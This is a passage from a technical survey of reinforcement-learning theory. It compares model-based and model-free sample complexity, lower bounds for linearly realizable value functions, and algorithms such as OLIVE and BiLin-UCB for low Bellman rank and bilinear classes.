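The bound need not depend on the size of 𝓕. For any two candidate models and a third that supplies the policy, the learner can compute in advance which test function best separates the first two, and it needs only these functions. There are at most 2|M|³H of them, and the logarithm of this number is of the same order as log|M|.

### The algorithm in factored environments

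For factored MDPs, each test function is a sum of d functions, one per coordinate. Each of these takes the values of the coordinate's parents, the action, the step and the coordinate's next value, and returns +1 or −1. The misfit then equals the sum of the model's errors in predicting each coordinate.

That error depends on the state only through the values of the parents. Its average over a policy's data is the sum of the model's errors at each combination of parent values, weighted by the combination's probability under the policy. This is an inner product with one term per coordinate, action and combination, so at d = 20 the secret-path family has witness rank at most 20 × 2 × 4 = 160. The family's Bellman error matrix has rank 1,048,575, because each policy's data can rule out only that policy's own path.

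Under the definition of Sun and colleagues, the witness rank is never larger than the Bellman rank, because the matrix of Bellman errors is one of the matrices that the definition allows (with κ = 1). Steier's survey describes the two ranks as incomparable, but under this definition only the sample bounds are. The model-based bound contains log|M|, while the model-free bound contains the logarithm of the number of value functions, which is never larger than log|M|.

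For any factored MDP with known parents and rewards, the algorithm needs at most about d²L³HK²/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is polynomial in every parameter, but at d = 20 it is roughly 10¹⁷ even for ε = 1, far more than the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths a learner could try one by one. 2ᵈ exceeds the bound only when d is above about 70. The bound covers the worst case over all factored environments, and a learner that knows it is in the secret-path family needs just two episodes. The exponential gap is real, but at small sizes the general theorem alone is not a reason to prefer the model-based algorithm.

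The algorithm is also hard to run as written, because each round starts with a search for the most optimistic model that satisfies all the past tests, and Sun and colleagues know of no efficient way to do this. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (May 2026) still described algorithms for problems of low Bellman or witness rank as typically intractable. Later algorithms are simpler, though. *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) uses no test functions and no elimination. Its learner draws a model at random, favouring models that make the data more likely and predict more reward, and it is provably sample-efficient when the witness rank is small and the number of actions is finite. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) analyses an even simpler method, which fits a model by maximum likelihood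 and then plans with it. If the dynamics are the same at every step and total reward is at most 1, the method's sample complexity has almost no dependence on the horizon.

### How much depends on the class G

Sun and colleagues show how to get around their own lower bound. For each coordinate i and each value j among −1, 1 and 2, they add a reward function that equals 1 if the final value of coordinate i is not j. Pairing each of these 3d functions with every secret path enlarges the class by a factor of 3d + 1, or 61 when d = 20.

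At the last step, the profile now contains the values of these new functions. For every coordinate, exactly one of the three values is 0, and which one it is reveals the coordinate's value. The model-free learner can therefore identify the 2s, and one failed episode is again enough. The natural logarithm of the size of the class, the usual measure of statistical complexity, has risen only from 13.9 to 18.0, yet the exponential lower bound no longer holds.

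The theorem therefore depends on giving the learner the smallest class that is guaranteed to contain Q*. Sun and colleagues call this proper learning and defend it as the natural choice for a lower bound. Their defence has some merit, because a learner that uses the extra functions could fairly be called model-based. It knows the true reward function, so it knows that none of the extra functions is Q*, and it uses them only to read off the coordinates. It then works out the secret path, which is the only unknown part of the transition model. However, people who train value functions in practice do not start from the smallest possible class.

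Sun and colleagues also write that their construction implies that model-free methods cannot succeed in factored MDPs, which is too strong unless "model-free" is restricted to their definition. *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives a variant of variance-reduced Q-learning that does succeed, provided that it is given the factorization and can sample a next state for any state and action. It builds a next state by taking the next value of each coordinate from any sample in which that coordinate's parents and the action had the right values, so it doesn't need a sample for every state-action pair. With two actions and 20 coordinates, each with four values and one parent, a round of updates needs at most 160 samples instead of 2.2 trillion. The sample complexity matches that of their model-based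 algorithm up to logarithmic factors, so under these conditions there isn't even a polynomial gap.

This algorithm reads the coordinates, so the theorem of Sun and colleagues doesn't apply to it. It never estimates a transition probability, but it relies on the factorization, which is the most useful thing to know about the model. It also keeps a value for every state and action, which would be 2.2 trillion numbers here, against 14,080 for the factored model. Both algorithms store far fewer than S²A numbers, so, oddly, even the learner that stores the factored model counts as model-free under Strehl and Li's memory threshold, taken literally.

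Model realizability can also be a demanding assumption. Suppose the environment contains the 20 coordinates that matter and 10,000 others that change over time but never affect the reward. Q* does not depend on the others, so the value class doesn't have to grow. The factored model now has about 7 million parameters instead of 14,080, and the sample bound of Sun and colleagues grows with that number. The model class must also describe the irrelevant coordinates correctly.

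### Does a deep Q-network fall under the definition?

Sun and colleagues show that a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes a raw observation as input and outputs a value for each action, still satisfies the rule that a model-free learner has access only to a profile. Let G contain the network with every possible setting of its weights. Training requires the network's output and the gradient of that output with respect to each weight. One can approximate the gradient as closely as one likes by comparing two networks in G that differ slightly in that weight.

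A DQN is thus model-free using this G, but this G is much richer than the class in the theorem. With suitable weights, a network can output any single coordinate of its input, so the profile determines the whole observation, as it does in a table. The lower bound therefore does not apply to the DQN.

A DQN would not necessarily find the secret path quickly. Standard training uses the next state only to compute a target, which is the reward plus the highest value the network gives in that state. In the secret-path family, every reward is 0 until the first success, so a network that outputs 0 everywhere perfectly fits the data collected before then. The observations contain information about the path, but the training objective does not require the network to extract it.

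Young and colleagues found a similar effect in a small experiment on a three-by-three maze with the goal in a corner. The training data contained every transition in mazes with one wall, but for some mazes with two walls only the transitions along the path to the goal. In some cells of the two-wall mazes, most of 30 DQNs trained directly on these data chose the wrong direction, because they had carried over a preference that was right with only one wall. Young and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the next observation, and then trained DQNs on transitions that this model generated. Those DQNs chose correctly, apparently because the model had learned the simpler rule that a move succeeds if there is no wall in the target cell. Both approaches worked when the data included every transition in the two-wall mazes, and both failed when the data included none. This is a toy problem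 with hand-picked data, but the DQNs saw the full observation throughout, and the model had no built-in factored structure.

### A separation that also covers tree search

Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023), in *Efficiency Separation between RL Methods*, replace the G-profile with a restriction that fits neural networks better. Their learner can read a state's coordinates when it acts there, but it can evaluate a newly reached state only through functions it has learned from its data, so it never reads a final state directly. The learning procedure must also treat the coordinates symmetrically, so that shuffling them in the same way across all inputs makes no difference. Pinon and colleagues prove that a fully connected network with randomly initialized weights satisfies this condition on average over initializations.

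In their environments, the first transition randomly sends the learner left or right. On the left, its actions have no effect, and the episode ends in a rewarding state with probability 1/3. On the right, the environment records H − 2 actions. At the last step it erases the record and, for each action, writes a 1 into one of two fresh coordinates, depending on whether the action matched a secret word. The learner gets a reward only if every action matched, in which case it ends in the same rewarding state as on the left.

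All failed final states on the right contain the same number of 1s, and these 1s are in coordinates that were 0 in every state the learner has trained on. Permuting coordinates can therefore turn any such state into any other without changing the training data, so a symmetric learner must give them all the same value and must again guess among 2^(H−2) words.

Under this restriction, the learner can return to any state it has visited and sample more transitions from there. The lower bound therefore also applies to tree search, even with a perfect simulator, as long as the planner uses the simulator only as a black box that returns samples. For such a planner, the bound is on the number of simulator calls, so it is a lower bound on computation as well as experience.

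A simple goal-conditioned algorithm solves every problem in the family in a number of episodes polynomial in H. It plays random actions, sets its goal to a final state that gave the highest reward, and learns to predict a trajectory's action from its current and final states. It then plays the actions predicted for the goal. On the left, random play reaches the rewarding state in one episode out of six, so the chance of having missed it after 30 episodes is below 0.5%. On the right, the predictor learns which action switches on which coordinate even from failed episodes.

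This improves on the earlier separation because the model-based learner of Sun and colleagues has to know the family of environments in advance, while the goal-conditioned algorithm is not specific to its family. In experiments with neural networks, Pinon and colleagues gave the goal-conditioned algorithm 1,000 episodes and gave fitted Q-iteration (a batch version of Q-learning) and the policy-gradient method PPO 50,000 each. The two model-free methods stopped working after a modest increase in the horizon, while the goal-conditioned algorithm still succeeded at much longer horizons. One would expect the model-free methods to fail this way if they were close to guessing, because at H = 30 there are 268 million words and only about 25,000 of the 50,000 episodes go to the right-hand side.

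The lower bound applies to tree search with an exact model, but not to several methods outside the restricted class that never predict a next state, such as networks that infer which action led from one state to another, and value functions that take a goal as an additional input. The division therefore differs from the usual one between model-free and model-based methods. Pinon and colleagues don't claim that all of the methods outside the class would solve their problems. They also point out that goal-conditioned learning is not always sound when outcomes are uncertain, since an action that preceded a good outcome need not have caused it. The lower bound also doesn't cover networks whose architecture treats some coordinates differently from others, because they don't satisfy the symmetry condition.

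## Environments where only the optimal value function is linear

A correct model class helped in factored environments because one failed episode could rule out many candidate models at once. The tree with one leaf per action sequence showed that correctness alone is not enough for this. The factor 1/ε² in its K^(H−1)/ε² bound comes from noise. If every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability 1/2 + ε, the learner has to visit a leaf about 1/ε² times to tell which kind it is. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used such a construction in 2016 to prove a lower bound for learners with a correct value class, and Sun and colleagues adapted it to learners with a correct model class.

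A linear value function seems to remove the difficulty, because it ties the values of different leaves together. The designer supplies a feature map φ, which turns each state-action pair into a list of d numbers, and assumes that for each step h there is an unknown vector θₕ with

Q*ₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θₕ

The d numbers in θₕ determine the optimal value of every action in every state, however many states there are. This assumption is not enough for learning with polynomially many episodes, but whether it was enough remained a major open problem until 2020.

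### Why the problem looks like regression

If the learner could measure Q*(s, a) for any pair it chose, with noise of standard deviation 1, least squares would be enough to estimate Q*. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that, with d features, N measurements can be spread over the pairs so that the variance of the fitted value is at most about d/N at every pair, including pairs never measured. With 20 features, 2,000 measurements bring the standard error down to about 0.1 or less everywhere.

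The learner observes the return of the policy it plays. This return is an unbiased sample of Q*(s, a) only if the learner acts optimally after a, which it does not yet know how to do. Algorithms usually work backwards instead, fitting the last step first and using the fitted values as targets for the step before. But if the targets are wrong by up to e, a fit with d features can be wrong by up to √d · e at other pairs, and these errors carry into the targets for the next regression. With 20 features, ten steps can multiply the error by 3.2 million.

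This method is called least-squares value iteration. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, prove that it finds a policy within δ of the best from about H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² samples, given a generator. The bound is exponential in H, as the arithmetic suggests. (Under Bellman completeness the targets are themselves linear, and the errors do not multiply in this way.)

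### Exponentially many directions in d dimensions

No method can avoid the exponential in general, because a high-dimensional space holds exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors. At most d vectors in a d-dimensional space can be at right angles to each other, but the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives about exp(γ²d/8) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most γ in absolute value. With γ = 1/4 and d = 2,000, that is more than six million vectors.

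If each action has a different one of these vectors as its features, and θ is the vector v* of one action, then the linear value v · v* is 1 for that action and between −1/4 and 1/4 for all the others. A linear function of 2,000 features can therefore single out one action among six million, almost as a table could.

This alone does not make learning hard, because in a one-step problem the learner can measure the small values of the other actions, and about d of them determine θ. Proving a lower bound requires hiding these values from the learner.

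Du, Kakade and colleagues, in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), hide the single rewarding leaf of an action-sequence tree by allowing the linear function to be slightly wrong. The true Q* is 1 on the path to that leaf and 0 elsewhere. Nearly orthogonal features reproduce this up to an error of γ, with θₕ equal to the feature vector of the state-action pair on the path at step h. A tree with 20 steps and two actions has about a million pairs at the last step, so an exactly linear Q* with unrelated leaves would need about a million features. Allowing an error of 0.1 reduces this to about 11,000.

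The learner still needs on the order of 2ᴴ episodes because the tree is unchanged. This bound holds with only two actions and deterministic transitions, even if the learner knows the transitions and only the location of the reward is unknown. The theorem covers errors of order √(H/d), and it holds even if the value functions of all policies, not only Q*, are linear up to that error.

The bound applies when the required accuracy is finer than the features support. If the value functions of all policies are linear up to an error e, known algorithms that use a generator find a policy within about √d · e of the best in polynomial time. In the example, √d · e is about 10 and the total reward is at most 1, so this guarantee is trivial.

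### Exact linearity and a shrinking signal

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved the first exponential lower bound for an exactly linear Q*. Their environments are trees in which one hidden action a* is best in every state. Playing a* gives an immediate reward, after which no more reward can be earned in the episode. Any other action gives no reward and leads to a new node, where a* is still available.

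The value of a wrong action is therefore the value of playing a* one step later. To be linear, it must also match the inner product of two nearly orthogonal vectors, up to a constant that is the same for all actions. Weisz and colleagues satisfy both conditions by making the reward for a* shrink by a factor of about (1 − γ)/(2γ) with each step. The small inner product at one step is then just large enough to account for the whole reward at the next. With γ = 1/8 the factor is 3.5, so over 20 steps the reward becomes billions of times smaller.

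At the first step, a* is better than every other action by at least 1/4. A learner that tries other actions can get evidence about a* only from the rewards of the last step, which are random and almost always zero. The learner must therefore either try a large share of the exponentially many actions or sample the last step exponentially many times. This takes at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2ᴴ)) queries, where Ω hides constants, even with a generator.

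### A constant gap between actions

The advantage of a* is tiny in the last steps, so an obvious fix is to assume a gap, meaning that in every state the best action beats the second-best by at least a constant Δ. This works with a generator. The learner first fits Q* at the last step with error below Δ/2, which identifies the optimal action in every state there. It then samples state-action pairs at the step before and continues with those optimal actions, so the returns are unbiased samples of Q* and errors no longer multiply as it works backward.

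A learner without a generator has to reach the relevant states by itself. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, prove that a gap is then not enough. Their environment, which they call a leaking complete graph, has m actions, one state for each action and a terminal state. The vectors have γ = 1/6, so m is about exp(d/288). Before the last step, it works as follows:

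- In state i, action j costs pᵢⱼ/3, where pᵢⱼ = vᵢ · vⱼ + 1/3, a number between 1/6 and 1/2. It leads to state j with probability pᵢⱼ and otherwise to the terminal state.
- The hidden action a* leads to the terminal state and pays vᵢ · v* + 1/3, which is at least 1/6.
- Action i, played in its own state i, leads to the terminal state and pays 1/8.

After a wrong action j, the learner can still play a* in state j and receive vⱼ · v* + 1/3. The value of action j is therefore −pᵢⱼ/3 + pᵢⱼ(vⱼ · v* + 1/3) = pᵢⱼ(vⱼ · v*). The penalty −pᵢⱼ/3 cancels the constant, so the value is exactly linear in v*. This value is at most 1/12, and the gap between the best and second-best actions is at least 1/24 in every state.

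Before the last step, the rewards and transition probabilities of all actions other than a* do not depend on which action is a*. A learner therefore gets information only by playing a*, one of m actions, or by reaching the last step without entering the terminal state, because the rewards there depend on v*. Each transition avoids the terminal state with probability at most 1/2, so with 30 steps the chance of reaching the last step this way is below one in 500 million. The resulting lower bound on the number of samples is exponential in min(d, H).

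The bound covers every algorithm, including a model-based one that receives the full list of m environments and can plan perfectly in each, even though the logarithm of m is only d/288. It still holds if every state can be reached with certainty by some policy. Wang and colleagues show this by modifying the environment so that a* leads to a special state from which all others are reachable, but a learner that never finds a* cannot use that state.

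This result shows that learning without a generator can require exponentially more samples than learning with one, whereas in small state tables exploration requires almost no extra samples. However, the constants make the bound weak when there are few features. The graph has about a billion actions with 6,000 features but only 32 with 1,000. The theorem describes how the number of samples grows and does not show that a problem with a few hundred features is hard.

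### Fewer actions

Both exact constructions need exponentially many actions, which left open whether an algorithm could succeed with a number of samples polynomial in the number of actions A. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) rules this out. It proves an exponential lower bound on the number of samples once A is at least min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)), which is 10 for 10,000 features and 100 steps. The transitions are deterministic, and the learner again has a generator.

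Choosing an action bit by bit, so that one choice among 1,024 actions becomes ten binary choices, is not a general way around the lower bound. It adds intermediate states, for which the learner needs new features, and the lower bound implies that no general method can derive suitable features of moderate dimension from the old ones.

When transitions are deterministic and the number of actions A is fixed, the planner TensorPlan succeeds with a number of queries polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where d is the number of features and H the number of steps. With d = 10, H = 10 and δ = 0.1, (dH/δ)^A is a million for two actions and 10³⁰ for ten. In 2021 Weisz and colleagues left open whether a linear Q* suffices for planning with polynomially many queries when transitions are random and the number of actions is fixed.

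| Lower bound | What is linear | Actions | Access and transitions | Cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | every policy's values, up to an error of order √(H/d) | 2 | deterministic, known | exponential in H, for suitable d |
| Weisz and colleagues (2020) | Q*, exactly | exponentially many | generator, deterministic | min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2ᴴ)) |
| Wang and colleagues | Q*, exactly, with gap 1/24 | exponentially many | no generator, random | 2^Ω(min(d, H)) |
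| Weisz and colleagues (2021) | Q*, exactly | min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) | generator, deterministic | 2^Ω(min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2))) |

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) reaches the same conclusion in a different way, by showing that the decision-estimation coefficient, a general measure of difficulty, is exponential for problems with a linear Q*.

### What restores learning

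If transitions and rewards are both deterministic, a linear Q* is enough for efficient learning. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that a learner then needs to act suboptimally at most d times. Without noise, each return gives an exact linear equation for θ. Whenever an optimistic prediction is wrong, the learner gains an equation that the earlier ones did not imply, and d independent equations determine θ.

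Deterministic transitions are enough when combined with a constant gap, or with a fixed number of actions if the learner can return to earlier states. They are not enough alone, because random rewards at the last step can still hide tiny differences, as in the trees above.

With random transitions and no generator, Wang and colleagues combine the gap with a low-variance condition. For any policy π and step, let X be the amount by which π falls short of the optimal value in the state it reaches. The condition is

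E[X²] ≤ C · (E[X])²

for a moderate constant C. It excludes policies whose losses are concentrated in states they rarely visit. If a policy loses a fixed amount in a state that it reaches with probability p, and nothing elsewhere, C must be at least 1/p. In the leaking graph, 1/p can be more than 500 million after 30 steps. A second condition that works excludes feature distributions dominated by rare, very large values. Gaussian features satisfy it.

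The algorithm checks whether estimates fitted on old data are also accurate on the states its latest policy reaches. If they are not, it also collects data with that policy and refits the estimates. It needs polynomially many episodes, regardless of the number of actions.

Another remedy is to give the learner better access to the environment. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the best action's value exceeds the second-best's by a sizeable gap, a learner can succeed without a full generative model if it can return to states it has already visited. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues) does not require a gap, but its learner can reset and ask an expert policy for a small number of actions.

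Other assumptions concern the features. One is that the optimal state value V*, the value of the best action in each state, is also linear over the whole state space. Another is that the value function Q^π of every policy π is linear in the same features, with a separate vector θ for each policy.

### When the value functions of all policies are linear

If Q^π is linear for every policy π, regression becomes useful again, because the return after (s, a) under π is an unbiased sample of Q^π(s, a) even when π is a poor policy. The learner can fit Q^π, improve the policy and repeat. With a generative model, this takes polynomially many samples. *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) showed that polynomially many samples also suffice without one, which had been an open problem.

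When the value functions of all policies are linear in the features, they contain a lot of information about the model. Take two policies that differ only in their choice at one state z, where one choice is worth g more than the other. At an earlier state-action pair (s, a), the values of the two policies differ by g times the probability of reaching z. Both values are linear in the features, so this probability is too, with coefficients that grow like 1/g. If every state had actions of clearly different value, the transitions would be linear in the features, and the environment would be a linear MDP, for which efficient algorithms exist.

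The exceptions are states in which the choice of action makes almost no difference to the value under any policy. Suppose that in state z, going left gives a reward of 0.5 now and nothing later, while going right gives nothing now and 0.5 later. Both actions have value 0.5 under every policy, so they can share one feature vector even though they lead to different next states. The features then don't determine the transitions out of z. But a learner can skip z by always going left there and adding the reward to that of the previous step. Skipping all such states leaves a linear MDP.

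A learner does not know in advance which states to skip, so the SkippyEleanor algorithm guesses them, runs an optimistic method for linear MDPs on the rest, and refines its guess when the data contradict it. It finds a policy within ε of the best after at most about H¹¹d⁷/ε² steps of interaction, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 features, episodes of 10 steps, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 1, that formula gives 10¹⁸ steps. The bound shows that polynomially many samples are enough, but Weisz and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to run the algorithm.

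*Sample and Oracle Efficient Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Value Functions* (Mhammedi, 2025) later reduced the computation required. Its algorithm uses polynomially many episodes and polynomially many calls to a classification subroutine that penalizes some mistakes more than others. The subroutine has an efficient implementation when the number of features is constant, but in general it may be NP-hard.

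Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, give the first algorithm that is efficient in both episodes and computation without a simulator, for environments with deterministic transitions. Starting states and rewards may be random. The obstacle they had to overcome is that old returns become misleading when the policy changes, and a learner that may never see the same state twice cannot collect them again. Their method has four parts:

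1. In a state where the data do not yet cover some action well, the learner takes such an action. Elsewhere it takes the action with the highest estimated value.
2. After the episode, it finds the last step at which it took a poorly covered action.
3. It stores only that state-action pair, with the total reward from there to the end.
4. Once the data cover all actions in a state, it freezes the choice there, and later data never change it.

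Every state after the stored pair is frozen, so all later policies would follow the same path from that pair, and the stored return remains valid. The regret over T episodes is about √(d²H⁶T), and this dependence on d and T is the best possible for one-step problems. A simpler version of the algorithm comes within ε of the best in all but about d²H⁴/ε² episodes. For the same 10 features and 10 steps, with ε = 1, there are about a million such exceptions. On two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and an inverted pendulum, the algorithm did better with freezing than without it.

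The argument fails when transitions are random, because one trajectory from a pair does not show that the other possible trajectories also stay in frozen states. Ke and colleagues leave this case open. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) gives hardness results for the case where the assumption on policies is relaxed so that linearity holds only for a restricted set of them.

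## Environments with low-rank or bilinear Bellman errors

In the trees and the leaking graph, a learner can follow one policy for thousands of episodes and learn almost nothing about the others. Jiang and colleagues found the first general condition that prevents this for learners that fit only value functions. The condition is that the matrix of Bellman errors, with a row for each policy that collects data and a column for each hypothesis, has low rank. When it holds, data that refute one hypothesis usually refute many others, and OLIVE succeeds after polynomially many episodes, regardless of the number of states.

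### Bellman rank

The identity behind optimism uses the average Bellman error of a hypothesis on the data of its own policy. A learner can also test a hypothesis f on the data of another hypothesis g. It follows g's policy until step h, switches to f's policy π_f, and computes the average

Eₕ(g, f) = E[ f(sₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − f(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) ]

where π_f picks both aₕ and aₕ₊₁. For each step, these numbers form a matrix with a row for each data-collecting hypothesis g and a column for each tested hypothesis f. The Bellman rank is the largest rank among the H matrices. If it is d, every entry is an inner product x(g) · w(f) of two vectors with d entries, one of which depends only on the policy that collected the data and the other only on the hypothesis under test.

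In the two-step example from the start, the wrong guess f has a Bellman error of 0 in state x and 0.7 in state y at the second step. The policy of Q* reaches x and y with probability 1/2 each, so the average error of f on its data is 0.35. The policy of f always goes to y, so the average error there is 0.7. Each average is the inner product of (probability of x, probability of y) with (error in x, error in y). The same calculation works for any tabular problem, so the Bellman rank is at most the number of states S. A class of a million value functions gives a matrix with a trillion entries, but with two states its rank is at most 2.

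The rank can also be small when the number of states is huge. Suppose a robot moves around a small grid and sees only camera images, and the value functions in the class depend only on the current image. Jiang and colleagues show that the Bellman rank is then at most the number of grid positions, regardless of how many images there are. For the linear quadratic regulator with n state variables and quadratic value functions, the rank is at most n² + 1. OLIVE doesn't apply directly to that problem because it needs a finite set of actions to sample from.

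### Why OLIVE finishes in few rounds

Suppose F contains Q*, the Bellman rank is d, there are K actions and the total reward is at most 1. In each round, OLIVE plays the policy of the most optimistic remaining function f for on the order of H²/ε² episodes. It stops if f's average Bellman errors add up to at most 5ε/8. Otherwise it picks a step h where the error is at least 5ε/(8H), collects a second batch of episodes with random actions at that step, and discards every function whose estimated error there exceeds ε/(12H√d) in absolute value.

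Without sampling noise, the learner could discard every function whose error isn't zero. If it later picks a function f that fails at the same step h, then w(f) · x(g) = 0 for every earlier g, because f survived the earlier tests at that step. But f fails on its own data, so w(f) · x(f) is not zero, and x(f) can't be a linear combination of the earlier vectors x(g). A d-dimensional space has at most d linearly independent vectors, so each step causes at most d rounds and the whole run takes at most dH. With d = 10 and H = 10, that is at most 100 rounds, however many functions F contains.

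This argument fails with noisy data, because the surviving functions have small errors instead of zero errors, and vectors can be linearly independent while pointing in almost the same direction. The proof for noisy data instead tracks the volume of an ellipsoid around the vectors w(f) of the surviving functions, as the witness rank proof does. A function that starts a new round has a true error of at least ε/(2H) on its own data, while any function that survives the round's test has a true error of at most ε/(6H√d), which is 3√d times smaller.

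Rescale the ellipsoid to a ball of radius 1. The survivors of the new test then lie in a thin slice through the centre, which extends at most 1/(3√d) to either side. The smallest ellipsoid around this slice has a half-width of at most 1/3 across the slice and is slightly wider than the ball in the other directions. Its volume is at most √e/3, or about 0.55, of the ball's volume. As in that proof, the ellipsoid can't shrink below a certain size, so the number of rounds is at most about

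dH · log(6H√d · ζ/ε) / log(5/3)

where ζ bounds the product of the lengths of the two vectors. For a table with d = 10 states, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,800 rounds instead of 100.

The threshold for discarding functions determines the size of the second batch. Estimating every function's error to within about ε/(H√d) takes on the order of dH²K·log|F|/ε² episodes, where the factor K comes from the random actions. Multiplying by dH rounds gives

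d²H³K · log(|F|/δ) / ε²

episodes, up to other logarithmic factors. With d = 10, H = 10, K = 4, ε = 0.1 and a million functions, this is about 550 million episodes before constants. The lower bound that Jiang and colleagues prove for small tables is of order dKH/ε², or 40,000 here. If the learner doesn't know d, it can guess a value and keep doubling it, at almost no extra cost.

OLIVE uses a polynomial number of episodes, but in each round it searches the entire function class for the most optimistic candidate not yet eliminated. Modi, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* that OLIVE is computationally inefficient even for small tabular problems.

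### Bilinear classes

OLIVE's proof works under a weaker condition than a low-rank matrix of Bellman errors. It needs each hypothesis's Bellman error on its own data, because these errors bound the learner's loss. Any quantity that the learner can measure and that has the form of an inner product can replace the other entries of the matrix. *Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) turned this observation into a more general definition.

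A hypothesis in their framework can be a value function or a model, as long as it comes with a Q-function and a policy. Let f* be the true hypothesis. The class is bilinear if, for each step, there are functions W and X that map hypotheses to d-dimensional vectors and satisfy two conditions:

- **Bounded error.** The average Bellman error of f on its own data is at most |(W(f) − W(f*)) · X(f)| in absolute value.
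- **Shared data.** There is a discrepancy function, which the learner can compute from an observed transition and a candidate g. For every g in the class, its average over data collected with f is (W(g) − W(f*)) · X(f), up to sign.

The learner must know the discrepancy function but not W or X. Under the shared-data condition, the learner can test every candidate on one batch of episodes. A class with low Bellman rank qualifies, with the Bellman error, weighted to correct for random actions, as the discrepancy.

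The choice of discrepancy allows model classes to qualify too. Suppose a designer has d simulators of a warehouse, and the real warehouse is a mixture of them with unknown weights θ*. A hypothesis g is then a weight vector θ_g. The Bellman error of g is a poor discrepancy here because it contains g's own value function, which depends on the weights in a complicated way. Du and colleagues use the value function V_f of the hypothesis that collected the data instead. Their discrepancy is the value that g predicts for r + V_f(s′), minus the value observed. Its average is

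(θ_g − θ*) · X(f)

where X(f) lists the average of r + V_f(s′) that each simulator predicts on f's data. When g = f, the discrepancy is the ordinary Bellman error of f, so the bounded-error condition holds as well.

Several value-based problems also fit the definition. In one, the occupancy of every policy is an inner product of d-dimensional vectors, and F can be any class that contains Q*, including a class of neural networks. Adding test functions extends the definition to problems of low witness rank. Factored environments therefore qualify when the hypotheses are models, although their Bellman rank can be exponential. The definition covers both model-free and model-based learning, and the same proof can work for both. The two approaches differ in the discrepancy they measure and in whether the bound contains the logarithm of the number of value functions or of models.

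In each iteration, the BiLin-UCB algorithm picks the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward among those that fit the earlier data, and then collects a batch of episodes with that hypothesis's policy. A hypothesis fits if, at each step of the episode, the sum of its squared average discrepancies, one from each earlier batch, is at most a fixed limit. After T iterations, the algorithm returns the best of the policies it played.

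The true hypothesis f* always fits, because its discrepancies average to zero apart from noise. The chosen hypothesis f is therefore optimistic, and the loss of its policy is at most the sum over steps of |(W(f) − W(f*)) · X(f)|. The limit on past discrepancies makes W(f) − W(f*) nearly orthogonal to the X vectors of all earlier iterations, so the inner product can be large only if X(f) points in a direction that those vectors barely cover.

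The proof measures coverage with a matrix Σ, the sum of XXᵀ over earlier iterations plus a small multiple λ of the identity. Adding a new vector X multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + XᵀΣ⁻¹X. With vectors of bounded length, the determinant can grow at most like T^d, so it can increase by a constant factor only about d times, up to a logarithmic factor. After roughly dH iterations, at least one must have used a policy whose X vectors were already well covered at every step, and that policy is nearly optimal. This elliptical potential argument comes from the theory of linear bandits and is shorter than the ellipsoid proof for OLIVE.

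With rewards of at most 1 per step and a finite hypothesis class 𝓗, BiLin-UCB needs on the order of

d²H⁷ · log|𝓗| / ε²

episodes, up to other logarithmic factors. Problems of low Bellman rank need random actions, which add a factor of K. On the same reward scale, OLIVE's bound is d²H⁵K·log|F|/ε², so the more general algorithm has a bound that is worse by H². Work on the decision-estimation coefficient has since improved the regret rates for bilinear classes.

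### Linear Q* and V*: few samples, hard computation

A linear Q* alone can require exponentially many samples. Du and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if the optimal state value V* is linear too, so that

Q*(s, a) = w* · φ(s, a) and V*(s) = θ* · ψ(s)

for known feature maps φ and ψ. A hypothesis is a pair (w, θ) that is consistent in every state, meaning that the highest w · φ(s, a) over actions equals θ · ψ(s). On one transition its Bellman error is w · φ(s, a) − r − θ · ψ(s′). The true pair has an average error of zero, so subtracting its error leaves the average unchanged and gives

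(w − w*) · φ(s, a) − (θ − θ*) · ψ(s′)

This is linear in the unknown vectors, so its average over any policy's data is an inner product, as the definition requires. If only Q* is linear, the next state's value is a maximum over actions of w · φ(s′, a′), which is not linear in w. With d features in total, BiLin-UCB needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of actions.

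Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomized algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This holds with two actions and deterministic transitions, even if the algorithm can query any state directly.

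The proof turns a logical formula into an environment. The formula has v true-or-false variables and clauses of three variables each, and at most one assignment satisfies it. A state consists of an assignment and the number l of steps taken so far. The three actions flip the three variables in the first clause that the current assignment violates. At least one of those variables has the wrong value, so at least one action brings the assignment closer to the solution. An episode ends when the learner reaches the solution or runs out of steps, and it then pays a reward of 1 with probability

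(1 − (l + D)/(H + v))ʳ

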